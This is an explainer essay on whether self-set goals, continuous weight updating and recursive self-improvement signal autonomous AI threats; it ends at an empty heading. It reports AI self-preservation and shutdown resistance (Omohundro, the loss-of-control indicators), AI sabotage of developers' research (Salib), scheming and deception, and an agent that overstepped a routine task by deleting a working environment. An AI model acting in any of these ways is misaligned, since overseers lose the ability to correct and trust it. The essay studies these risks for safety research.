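# Self-set goals, continuous weight updating and recursive self-improvement as warning signs of autonomous AI threats

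## How AI models are normally trained, and what the three capabilities would change

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, then ordinarily test the model and release it with the weights fixed, so the model people use is the one that passed the tests. Three capabilities would change this arrangement: setting its own goals, continuously changing its own weights after release, and improving the process that produces the next, better system. Some researchers treat these capabilities as signs that dangerous AI systems acting outside human control are coming closer.

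People often treat the three capabilities as one. In an explanation of self-improving AI, the German news magazine Der Spiegel (2026) wrote that future algorithms could "set their own goals and optimize themselves accordingly", but a system could have either of these capabilities without the other. Telling the three apart takes some knowledge of what training does to a model.

### Weights, loss and a gradient step

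A model can be as small as y = w·x, with a single weight, w. Suppose w starts at 2.0 and the training data consist of one example, in which x = 3 and the right answer is y = 9. The model returns 2.0 × 3 = 6, which is 3 too low. Training uses a single number, called the loss, to measure how wrong the answer is. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (6 − 9)² = 9.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. For the squared error it equals 2·x·(w·x − y), which comes to 2 × 3 × (−3) = −18. The minus sign means that a larger w would give a smaller loss. A gradient step moves the weight a little way against the gradient, and a setting called the learning rate fixes how far. With a learning rate of 0.01:

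new w = 2.0 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18

The model's prediction is now 2.18 × 3 = 6.54, and the squared error has dropped from 9 to about 6.05. Each further step closes 18% of the remaining distance to the ideal weight, w = 3, so after ten steps w is about 2.86. Training would fail if the learning rate were too large. At 0.2, the first step would raise w to 5.6 and the prediction to 16.8, further from the target of 9 than at the start.

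A large language model trains on text in the same way. It predicts the next word, and the loss measures how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next in the training text. Software then computes a gradient for every weight at once. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI publication Transformer, gives an estimate of one trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

A model uses the same weights for many different answers, so training on a new example can make earlier answers worse. Suppose the toy model has reached w = 3 and then trains on an example with x = 2 and y = 2. One step lowers w to 2.84, which changes the answer for x = 3 from 9, the correct value, to 8.52. Researchers call the severe form of this problem catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it still affects large language models.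 This is one reason developers do not leave training running after they release a product. Another is that hostile users could teach the model whatever they liked.

### From pretraining to a frozen model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February 2026, describes the usual training sequence, which starts with pretraining. The model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that developers have not yet adapted for a particular use.

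In fine-tuning, people train an existing model further. They choose the data and the objective, and can test the result before release. In supervised fine-tuning, each example includes the right answer, like y = 9 above. The report illustrates this with a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and gradient steps make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly.

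A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model a lot. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation (Yang, 2026), reports that 1,000 carefully chosen worked examples turned a pretrained model into a competitive reasoning model. A thousand questions cannot teach a model mathematics, so Yang concludes that the ability was already latent in the pretrained weights and that fine-tuning drew it out. If so, whoever picks the examples can strongly influence which latent abilities fine-tuning draws out.

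Developers alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results satisfy them, then stop training. Some of the tests should be held-out tests, which use problems that were not in the training data, because a model can do well on familiar problems without having learned anything general. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A frozen model's weights do not change while it is in use. Users receive the same model that evaluators tested, so a test report written before release still describes the product months later.

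Companies collect feedback on a frozen model, fine-tune a new version and release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats repeated fine-tuning after release as normal practice. But training and use remain separate phases, so the developer can test each new version before releasing it.

### Context, memory and the scaffold

Much of what looks like learning in a chatbot happens outside the weights. A model's answers depend on its context, meaning the instructions, examples and documents that the software supplies with a question. Changing the context changes the answers but leaves the weights as they were. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares this to a thermostat, which responds to the temperature although its rule never changes.

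Memory features build on this. When Anthropic's chatbot Claude brings up something a user mentioned last week, software has stored the remark in a separate database and put it back into the context. Retrieval adds documents or web pages to the context in the same way. Transformer likens the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, so he tattoos clues on his body.

The prompts, tools, memory files and control loop around a model make up its scaffold, which turns the model into an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes a bare model that runs once from an agent, which is the same model running in a loop with tools and memory. A scaffold is ordinary software and text, so people can read and edit it. The agent can too, if it has permission, and can therefore change its own later behaviour substantially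 while its weights stay frozen.

For safety, the practical difference between memory and weights is that changes to memory are easier to undo. Someone can delete a memory file that contains something harmful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that if training has spread the same thing across the weights, nobody has a reliable way to remove that one lesson and leave the rest.

Changes to a model's weights can be temporary, though. In test-time training, software adjusts the weights during use to suit a particular question or session. Chen and colleagues describe the effect as lasting for a session, whereas changes to a scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. There are also hybrid approaches that update only a small set of weights. The popular technique low-rank adaptation trains extra weights on top of a frozen base model. Google's experimental Titans design goes further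 by letting a small memory module update its own weights in real time while the large core model stays unchanged.

### The three capabilities

A self-set goal is an aim that a system adopts and pursues even though nobody assigned it and it is not just a step in an assigned task. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to reach them, and goals from the sub-goals that serve them. In ordinary use, people set the goals and the AI is part of the system. An agent told to repair a program may install a missing software package that nobody mentioned, but this is only a sub-goal of the repair. A model that makes up mathematics problems to practise on is producing self-proposed tasks, which still serve an objective that people set. The definition can be hard to apply, because an observer has to know what the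 assignment was and then work out whether a surprising action served it.

Continuous weight updating means that a model's weights keep changing while it is in use. The Oxford initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Each time programmers accept, reject or correct one of its suggestions, its weights adjust, so after six months CodeBot is a different model from the one evaluators tested. This gradual movement away from the tested version is called drift. The initiative uses "continual learning" only for changes to the weights, while others use it for any lasting change from experience after release, including changes to memory files. In that broader sense, continuous weight updating is one form of continual learning. Transformer mentions social media feeds, which already adjust to their users in real time, as a rough precedent. However, the initiative judged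 in January 2026 that the most capable general-purpose models did not yet learn this way at scale.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps produce a better system that is in turn better at producing the next. Repetition alone does not qualify. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes recursion from repetition by whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement is made. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly separates changes that only persist into later sessions from changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates.

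In the toy model, a thousand gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.01 each improve w, but the rule for improving it stays the same. Suppose a system changes the learning rate to 0.05. Each step then closes 90% of the remaining distance instead of 18%, so the change has improved the process of improvement. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) requires this sort of comparison as proof that the changed process beats a frozen copy of the old one at making the next improvement. Starting from w = 2.18, the old rule reaches 2.33 in one step and the new one reaches 2.92. This completes one turn of the loop. For the loop to continue, the improved system would also have to be better at finding changes like the new learning rate, but a model with one weight cannot find such changes.

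Yang calls an AI continually self-improving if it meets three conditions: it keeps adding new knowledge to its weights without forgetting, it generates its own training signal and improves from it, and it chooses its own learning algorithm. The first comes close to continuous weight updating, although it does not require learning during use. The third comes close to recursive self-improvement. None of the conditions requires the AI to set its own goals. Chen and colleagues also state that their classification of the field takes the objective as given. Most of the technical literature on self-improvement concerns systems that get better at something people chose.

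### Five questions to ask of any system

Fine-tuning and continuous weight updating use the same arithmetic. Suppose a model with w = 2.0 predicts 6 for x = 3. In fine-tuning, a developer picks the example x = 3, y = 9, runs one gradient step, checks that the prediction has moved to 6.54, and releases the model with w = 2.18. In continuous weight updating, the model is already in use when a user asks about x = 3, gets 6, and types in 9 as a correction. The software runs the same gradient step, and the next user to ask gets 6.54. Someone who saw only the weights before and after could not tell which process had changed them.

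An ordinary fine-tuning run and the imaginary CodeBot differ in who did what, and when. The table compares them on five questions, with the ordinary run as the baseline for judging anything more unusual.

| Question | Ordinary fine-tuning run | CodeBot with continuous weight updating |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the objective? | The developer, before the run starts | The developer, who decides that accepted suggestions count as success |
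| Who supplies the data? | The developer, who selects and filters it, even where a model wrote some of it | The users, by reacting to suggestions as they work |
| Who decides when an update happens? | The developer, who starts and stops the run | Nobody case by case; each reaction triggers an update |
| Who tests the result before use? | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators, and either can find grounds to hold the release back | Nobody, unless the developer builds in a check |
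| Does the result make the next round of improvement better? | Not by itself; people plan and run the next round | Not by itself; the update rule stays the same |

CodeBot's users and software now control its training data, the timing of its updates and, by default, its testing. The developer still sets the objective, and there is no recursive self-improvement. Real products can fall between the two columns. The coding assistant Cursor does, as its maker retrains it on users' reactions.

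People can also hand one part of training over to the model and keep the rest. In one of Yang's experiments, a model learned to write new training documents from a fixed collection of existing ones, for example by turning a scientific paper into a programming tutorial, without help from a stronger model. Training on the new documents worked better than repeating the old ones. For a model with 3 billion weights, it produced about 43% of the gain that twenty times as much unique data would have brought, and for one with 6 billion, 58%. The model supplied part of its own training data, but people still set the objective, scheduled the training and tested the outcome.

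Chen and colleagues emphasize testing most, and they sort systems by who or what validates an improvement. In the first group, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal judges the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control release. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall into the second group. The survey covers only published research, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can see the most advanced work inside companies only to the extent that the companies publish it.

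### A loop that runs through a laboratory

Self-improvement can involve a program rewriting its own code, and some researchers build agents that do this, but the definition does not require it. Sienicki and Sienicki trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. In their account, the improvement loop can run through a whole research setup of AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the "self" purely structural, meaning that AI improves the process that makes AI, but it need not be the same AI each time.

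A laboratory could close such a loop without anyone planning it. If an AI model helps engineers write training code and run experiments, the work goes faster, the next model is better, and that model gives more help with the one after it. Each training run might still be ordinary, with people choosing the objective and the data and testing the result. An inspector who looked at one run at a time would therefore miss that the answer to the last of the five questions had changed.

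*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop at this level, as an AI research and development system that generates, evaluates, trains and deploys its successors. Whether feedback builds up or dies away depends on the balance of four factors: how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, how much of that gain survives the rest of the pipeline, how long the gain takes to return as faster research, and how much harder improvements become as capability advances. Some of the gain is lost, for example, when AI speeds up only part of the work. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before, because the other half is no faster. According to the paper, people can remain heavily involved in a strong loop, provided that they evaluate and absorb the AI's contributions efficiently.

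Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that no such system exists yet. The essay describes a laboratory where Anthropic's model Claude writes most of the code and runs experiments while people choose the goals. That laboratory does not meet Anthropic's definition. A looser definition requires only that each system help make the next one better at making further improvements. Under that definition, the laboratory may already have part of the loop, and the remaining question is how strong the feedback is.

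### What counts as an autonomous AI threat

An autonomous AI threat is serious harm from an AI system that pursues aims outside human control, rather than from people who use AI as a tool. The definition covers an AI agent that breaks into a bank on its own account, but not a criminal who does so with an AI's help. The system need not be malicious or conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest looking at a system's capability, its autonomy, its access to the outside world, how long it can keep operating, how well it copes with people who try to stop it, and how strong the safeguards around it are. Chin and colleagues prefer a broader notion of lost control, which includes cases where AI-caused disruption alone leaves people unable to get what they want, even if no AI is in charge of anything. The narrower definition fits the three capabilities better, because the worry about each is that it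 removes a point at which people choose what a system is for, check what it has become, or decide what comes next.

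## Why researchers see these capabilities as warning signs, and the objections

### The argument step by step

Suppose a badly worded instruction leads a company's AI agent to start deleting customer records. With a typical agent, the company can stop the deletions by changing the instruction, because the agent has no other goal. Engineers can replay the incident on the same model, because its weights have not changed. The test results from before release also still reflect what the model can do. Researchers who treat the three capabilities as warning signs argue that each would take away one of these advantages.

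Researchers first point to self-set goals. An AI that does only what people assign becomes harmless once someone withdraws the assignment. An autonomous threat needs a goal that persists without an assignment, which a self-set goal provides. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls agency crucial because a system that can plan, use tools and pursue goals on its own can move away from its original purpose.

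A threat also has to survive people blocking its accounts, repairing the software it exploited and warning others. The same review divides autonomous replication, the ability of an AI to create and maintain copies of itself, into getting the weights onto an outside server and adapting to the new surroundings. A model with fixed weights can adapt only through its context and memory files. If it could update its weights, it could also build lessons from each failure into them, and defenders would then face a different model from the one they had studied.

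Finally, developers build safeguards around the abilities they have measured. If tests show that a model cannot break into a well-defended network, developers may not prepare for a time when it can. Recursive self-improvement could produce such abilities before testers look for them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical survey, warns that capability may compound faster than people can supervise it.

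Each capability alone leaves people some control. A frozen model with a goal of its own is dangerous, but it does not change while engineers look for the problem. A model that keeps learning under an assigned objective may drift, but its developer still defines success. A laboratory that improves its AI quickly can still decide how to use it. Together, the capabilities could reinforce one another. A system's actions produce some of the data it learns from, so a self-set goal could influence the system's training. Weight updates could then make the goal more lasting, and a system that helps build its successor could pass the goal on to a more capable model. The survey describes work in which a self-evolving agent embeds harmful traits in its own parameters, and concludes that a reassuring evaluation cannot certify such a system.

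Nobody has observed the whole combination, so this part of the argument relies on reasoning about how the capabilities would interact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds growing evidence of abilities that could undermine human control, but judges current ones insufficient for a loss of control. It recommends tracking precursors such as autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown and agents that improve their own scaffolds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts do not agree on which combination of capabilities, or what level of them, would be enough for a loss of control.

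*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum post, makes the general case in terms from control engineering. An open-loop system cannot use the results of its actions to change what it does, so a person has to step in to improve it and can exercise judgement when doing so. A closed-loop system adjusts itself. The post therefore proposes restricting AI that can change its own behaviour without a person in the loop. It also lists problems with the idea, including that two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when someone connects them, and that a frozen model with a memory file already counts as closed-loop in one sense. A commenter adds that factories have run closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Engineers limit how far and how fast those controllers may adjust anything, which suggests that the danger depends less on feedback than on what the loop can change and who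 sets its limits.

### Good, Omohundro and Bengio

The oldest part of the argument concerns capability. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". "Unquestionably" is too strong, because an explosion requires each improvement to add enough design ability to offset the growing difficulty of the next.

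Good said little about what the machine's goals would be. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) also quotes this condition.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built to play chess would, without careful design, resist being switched off and try to acquire resources. It would do so even if it didn't value survival for its own sake, because it can't win games while switched off and more computing power would help it win. By the same reasoning, almost any goal gives a system reason to improve itself. Omohundro also argued that most goals give a system reason to protect the goal itself. If someone changed a book-loving agent so that it enjoyed burning books, it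 would destroy the books it had wanted to preserve, so the agent has reason to prevent the change.

Philosophers now call this the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that very different final goals make the same few sub-goals useful. It usually appears beside the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, good or bad. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the standard illustration, in which a factory owner tells a powerful AI to maximise paper clip production and the AI strips the planet of minerals. Such a sub-goal is still a step in an assigned task, but it becomes a self-set goal if the system keeps pursuing it after the task ends or in place of the task.

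Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, applied these ideas to modern systems in his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He argued that a superintelligent, autonomous and goal-directed AI could be catastrophic if its goals did not firmly include human well-being. A malicious person could give it a destructive goal, it could adopt harmful sub-goals while pursuing an innocent one, or it could seize control of its reward signal and defend that control against people who might take it back. Bengio's argument is conditional, like Omohundro's, and neither shows that a particular training method produces a system that pursues goals so single-mindedly.

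### How researchers put the warning in 2026

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe three possible futures in Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*. AI progress could stall while people put existing models to wider use. AI could automate most AI development while people still set directions and judge results, which is the future Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to. Or AI systems could begin building their successors on their own. Their main worry about this last future is that today's rare cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intended, could compound with each generation. As a hypothetical example, a fault that appears in one task in 1,000 and doubles in frequency each generation would appear in about one in 31 after five generations.

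Favaro and Clark also consider the opposite outcome, in which well-aligned models discover better safety methods or halt development themselves. They doubt that people would necessarily be able to tell which outcome they were heading toward. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI also warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

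In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposed seven indicators of AI loss of control, using a method that intelligence agencies developed to warn of military attacks. An indicator is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, such as troops massing at a border, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. Some of the seven indicators correspond to the three capabilities, although the institute did not design them around those capabilities.

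| Indicator | What it covers | Closest of the three capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covert pursuit of misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Self-set goals |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | None in particular |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people | None in particular |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Self-set goals, if the aim outlasts the task |
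| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or help beyond set limits | None in particular |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competent pursuit of an unintended objective that looked right in training | Self-set goals that form during training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual loss of alignment after release | Continuous weight updating |

The institute treats recursive self-improvement as a future scenario within drift rather than giving it its own row. It suggests watching for unlogged model changes and unexpected movement in a model's parameters. These signs would help detect a system that secretly retrains itself, but not a laboratory whose staff openly use each model to build the next, because every change there would be logged.

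The accompanying warning levels run from 0, with no indicators anywhere, to 5, where control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work. Level 1 means researchers have seen indicators only in experiments, and level 3 means they have seen consistent patterns across several products in use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite examples of all seven indicators, from experiments and released products, but write that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. These claims are compatible because a system can deceive a user or drift without escaping anyone's control.

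Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that researchers even share a picture of what they are worried about. In October 2026 Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, joined a working group at an event of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. Its task was to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants had different outcomes in mind, and he sorts them into three levels:

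- **A supercharged version of today's AI.** It breaks into computers and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through connections that already exist.
- **An AI that acts in the physical world on its own.** It might run robot factories and build new ones, but people can still follow its reasoning.
- **An AI whose concepts are beyond people.** They see the world changing but cannot understand what is happening well enough to object usefully. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

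Better computer security would help with a supercharged version of today's AI but would do little about an AI that nobody can understand. Some researchers hope to have AI do the safety research, but Conitzer thinks that handing it over completely would still leave people with an alignment problem. They would have to align the AI in charge of the research before stepping back, and that would be their last piece of alignment work. He also notes that Favaro and Clark do not seem to have his most extreme level in mind, since they write that greater intelligence cannot bring elections forward or reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

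### Why developers might start the loop anyway

A warning sign helps only if someone acts on it. Conitzer uses a simple game to ask when two developers who understand the danger would start recursive self-improvement anyway. A developer who starts gains 1, but each start also causes both developers expected damage r, in the same units. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, it gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0.

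Starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other developer does, so a self-interested developer starts whenever r is below 1. If both start, each developer's result changes by 1 − 2r, so both would be better off if neither started whenever r is above 1/2. When r is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each developer's best choice leaves both worse off. When r is above 1, starting is a mistake even for a self-interested developer.

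But the damage may not be cumulative. If the technology either destroys everything or does not, and a second attempt adds no risk, then a developer whose rival has already started gains 1 by joining in, however large r is.

| Does damage add up? | r | Both start | Only A starts (A's result, B's result) | What self-interested developers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4, −1/4 | Both start, and both gain |
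| Yes | 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4, −3/4 | Both start, and both lose |
| Yes | 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | Neither starts |
| No | 3/2 | −1/2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | Both start or neither does, depending on what each expects |

Conitzer compares the last case to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Either neighbour's candle could burn the whole house down, so once one of them lights candles, the other loses nothing more by doing the same. He suggests that people could end up in this situation through habit. The neighbours have always lit small candles safely, and they keep lighting candles when the shops begin to sell only large ones. Similarly, developers who have always raced to build the next model may expect each other to race into recursive self-improvement.

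Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, this game has a stable outcome in which both players hold back, provided that each trusts the other to do so. Favaro and Clark similarly expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did too, but they point out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The game is deliberately simple, with two identical players and one number for the risk. Conitzer's larger objection is that nobody knows that number.

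### Would an AI want to build its replacement?

Omohundro's two conclusions are in tension. A system has reason to improve itself and to protect its goals, but the improved system might not have the same goals. Salib, a law professor, bases an objection on this tension. He argues that if a more capable AI with different goals threatens people, it also threatens the less capable AI that created it. Salib says readers can take words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors, because his argument requires only that systems act as if they had such states.

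Salib imagines an AI that developers trained by rewarding it for making paper clips. It made them by bending metal, and through training it came to value the bending itself. This is goal misgeneralisation, and Salib cites a real case in which an AI trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys it did not need. He then supposes that the paper clip AI trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor finds that casting is more efficient than bending and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but its different goal makes it a dangerous rival to the first AI. The first AI could not just copy its own goal into the successor, because learned goals are spread across billions of weights in a form nobody can read.

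Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: noticing this risk, improving itself, and aligning an improved system with its own goals. Salib works through all six possible orders. He thinks noticing the risk is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and alignment is hardest, since nobody has achieved it. If he is right, an AI would understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib predicted in 2024 that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AIs.

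The argument only partly covers changes to an AI's own weights. Salib explicitly includes an AI that allows further training to update its parameters, since the training could change its goals, so an AI that could choose would have reason to refuse. But continuous weight updating doesn't give the model a choice. In the imaginary CodeBot, for example, each programmer's reaction triggers an update. To protect its current goals, the model would have to understand how the updates work and behave in ways that steer them, which would itself be a warning sign.

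Salib acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover improvement driven by a company. He warns that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, and a footnote excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI, though he calls these a serious danger. Claude writes code for Anthropic's next models because employees assign the work, so no model has to decide that it wants a successor. A model that only wants to complete its assigned tasks also has no separate goal for a successor to threaten.

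If Salib is right, one route to an autonomous threat is less likely, but his objection describes another. He suggests that AIs might cooperate to stop people from building better ones, for example by corrupting research data or adding bugs to code, and that this could save humanity from superintelligence. It would also mean that AI systems were sabotaging their developers to pursue their own aims.

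### What the "self" is, and whether a closed loop can keep improving

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. If the loop runs through a whole laboratory, progress in one part may not carry over to the rest. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from training on problems whose answers software can check. Salvaggio argues that this progress does not show that models have also become better at choosing what to investigate. He points to an experiment in which AI agents handled the engineering for open research questions but did not abandon approaches that had clearly failed.

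Salvaggio also doubts that a sealed loop would keep improving. Copies of one model share the same training, so left to themselves they tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes a howl. Useful recursion needs a source of variety.

One reply is that the most important kind of recursive self-improvement does not require the strongest sense of "self". The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* separates an easy kind from a hard kind. In the hard kind, an AI redesigns itself while keeping the same memories and goals. In the easy kind, AI systems replace the human researchers who develop other, better AI. This loop runs through a laboratory and needs no single lasting self. The laboratory also takes in information from outside the models, because experiments return results that no model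 wrote and people still choose most of the problems.

Favaro and Clark expect progress to keep accelerating even if Claude never develops the judgement to choose good research problems, because each person would be directing far more work. In their view, AI seldom advances through brilliant ideas; researchers usually scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI can take over much of that work.

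Salvaggio's objection is therefore a strong argument against the idea that an AI could improve without limit in isolation, but a weaker one against the idea that a company could speed up its work with people still involved. It also suggests a risk he does not develop. If loops mainly improve what software can check, coding ability could improve much faster than qualities that are hard to score, and one of the hardest to score is whether a model has an aim of its own.

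### Compute, experiments and other limits on speed

Other sceptics expect physical and practical limits to slow the loop. *RSI Is the New AGI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, points to "data and compute bottlenecks", where compute means the chips and computer time used for training and experiments. If a ten-week round of improvement consists of four weeks of human work and six weeks of waiting for training runs, an AI that did the human work instantly would still need six weeks. It could go faster only with more chips, smaller experiments or more efficient training.

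Favaro and Clark accept much of this. They list chip production, energy and diminishing returns among the things that could stall progress, and report that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But AI can also work on reducing such bottlenecks. If it found a way to learn as much with half the computing, the six weeks of waiting would fall to three. How much of this is possible is an empirical question that neither side's arguments settle.

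A small trial by Conitzer gives some support to both sides. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did so after a single prompt, then tested various improvements at his request. The resulting model was poor, which Conitzer attributes to the small scale at which the AI could train it. AI can evidently carry out many of the steps unaided, but only organisations with a great deal of computing power can use them to produce a leading model.

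Some sceptics also suspect salesmanship. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay, alongside many sincere beliefs. Conitzer thinks some suspicion is healthy when AI companies are about to sell shares to the public, but wonders whether any company would advertise how damaging its product could be.

If these limits are real, they make a sudden explosion less likely and give people more time to test each new system. Slow progress can still produce abilities that testers miss, so that concern remains.

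### What a threat needs, and what only brings it closer

Warnings about the three capabilities often don't make clear whether a threat requires the capability or would only arise sooner or more easily with it. Salib, however, explicitly says that self-improvement is not necessary for catastrophe.

Self-set goals come closest to being necessary for an autonomous AI threat, mostly because people define the threat as serious harm from a system that pursues aims outside human control. But such an aim can form during training through goal misgeneralisation and remain in a frozen model, so the system doesn't need to be able to invent new goals while in use. Continuous weight updating is not necessary, because a frozen model can adapt to some extent through its context, memory and tools. Recursive self-improvement is not necessary either, because people can build a dangerously capable system themselves.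 Both would make a threat harder to contain, or bring it sooner.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a threat in which a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and other resources. They judge that current systems have not fully demonstrated the abilities this requires, though the gap is narrowing rapidly. Self-set goals, continuous weight updating and recursive self-improvement could all help such an agent.

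In the other, which Bollinger and colleagues call institutional compromise, an organisation gives an AI system wide access to something important, and the system mishandles it. Their hypothetical example is a defence ministry that hands supply planning to an AI. The system pursues efficiency, reroutes supplies on its own assessment and gives explanations that satisfy its overseers. Over six months the ministry comes to depend on it. When fighting starts, forward positions are short of supplies and the arrangements are too entrenched to undo quickly. Bollinger and colleagues say the scenario requires only existing capabilities. They point to a smaller real case from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine task, decided to delete and rebuild a working environment, and caused a 13-hour outage.

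Such a system does not need to escape, because people have already given it access. Another forum post, *recursive self improvement is three different things*, makes the same point about today's agents, whose owners grant them access freely. It is debatable whether the ministry's system counts as an autonomous AI threat, since it is still pursuing the efficiency target that people gave it, but the harm would be just as serious. An inspector who asked the ministry the five questions could get the same answers as for an ordinary fine-tuning run: the developer chose the objective, selected the data, scheduled the training and tested the model before release, and the system does nothing to improve its successor.

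## Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own training problems

People normally collect the problems that a model practises on during fine-tuning. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model makes up its own programming puzzles, tries to solve them and learns from the results, without any puzzles or answers written by people. Because the model picks what to practise, it can look like an AI that sets its own goals.

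The idea comes from game-playing programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a language model that practises alone needs another way to check its answers. Zhao and colleagues used the programming language Python because a computer can run a program and record the output.

### One round of the loop

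Every puzzle has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out the missing part. Suppose the program doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. Given the program and the input, the solver has to predict 12. Given the program and the 12, it has to find an input, and [6] is also correct because the software checks the answer by running the program. In the hardest version, the solver gets several inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on examples it has not seen.

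The same model proposes puzzles and solves them. As proposer, it typically sees six earlier puzzles and a request for a different one. Software runs the proposed program and rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives different outputs on two runs. Running the program also produces the correct answer. As solver, the model then earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights using its responses in both roles, making a response more likely if it scored above the average for its role and type of puzzle. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

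### How the reward picks out useful problems

A puzzle that the solver always gets right teaches it nothing, and neither does one it never gets right. To score a new puzzle, the software has the solver attempt it eight times. If s is the share of correct attempts, the proposer's reward is:

- 0, if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s, otherwise

| Correct attempts out of 8 | s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
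| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.875 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 |

For a puzzle with a true success rate of p, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%. Puzzles that the solver can only just solve give a lower average reward because the solver often fails all eight attempts, and the proposer then gets nothing. With a 5% chance of success, this happens about two-thirds of the time. As the solver improves, old puzzles become too easy to give much reward, so the proposer has to make harder ones.

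### What the model gained

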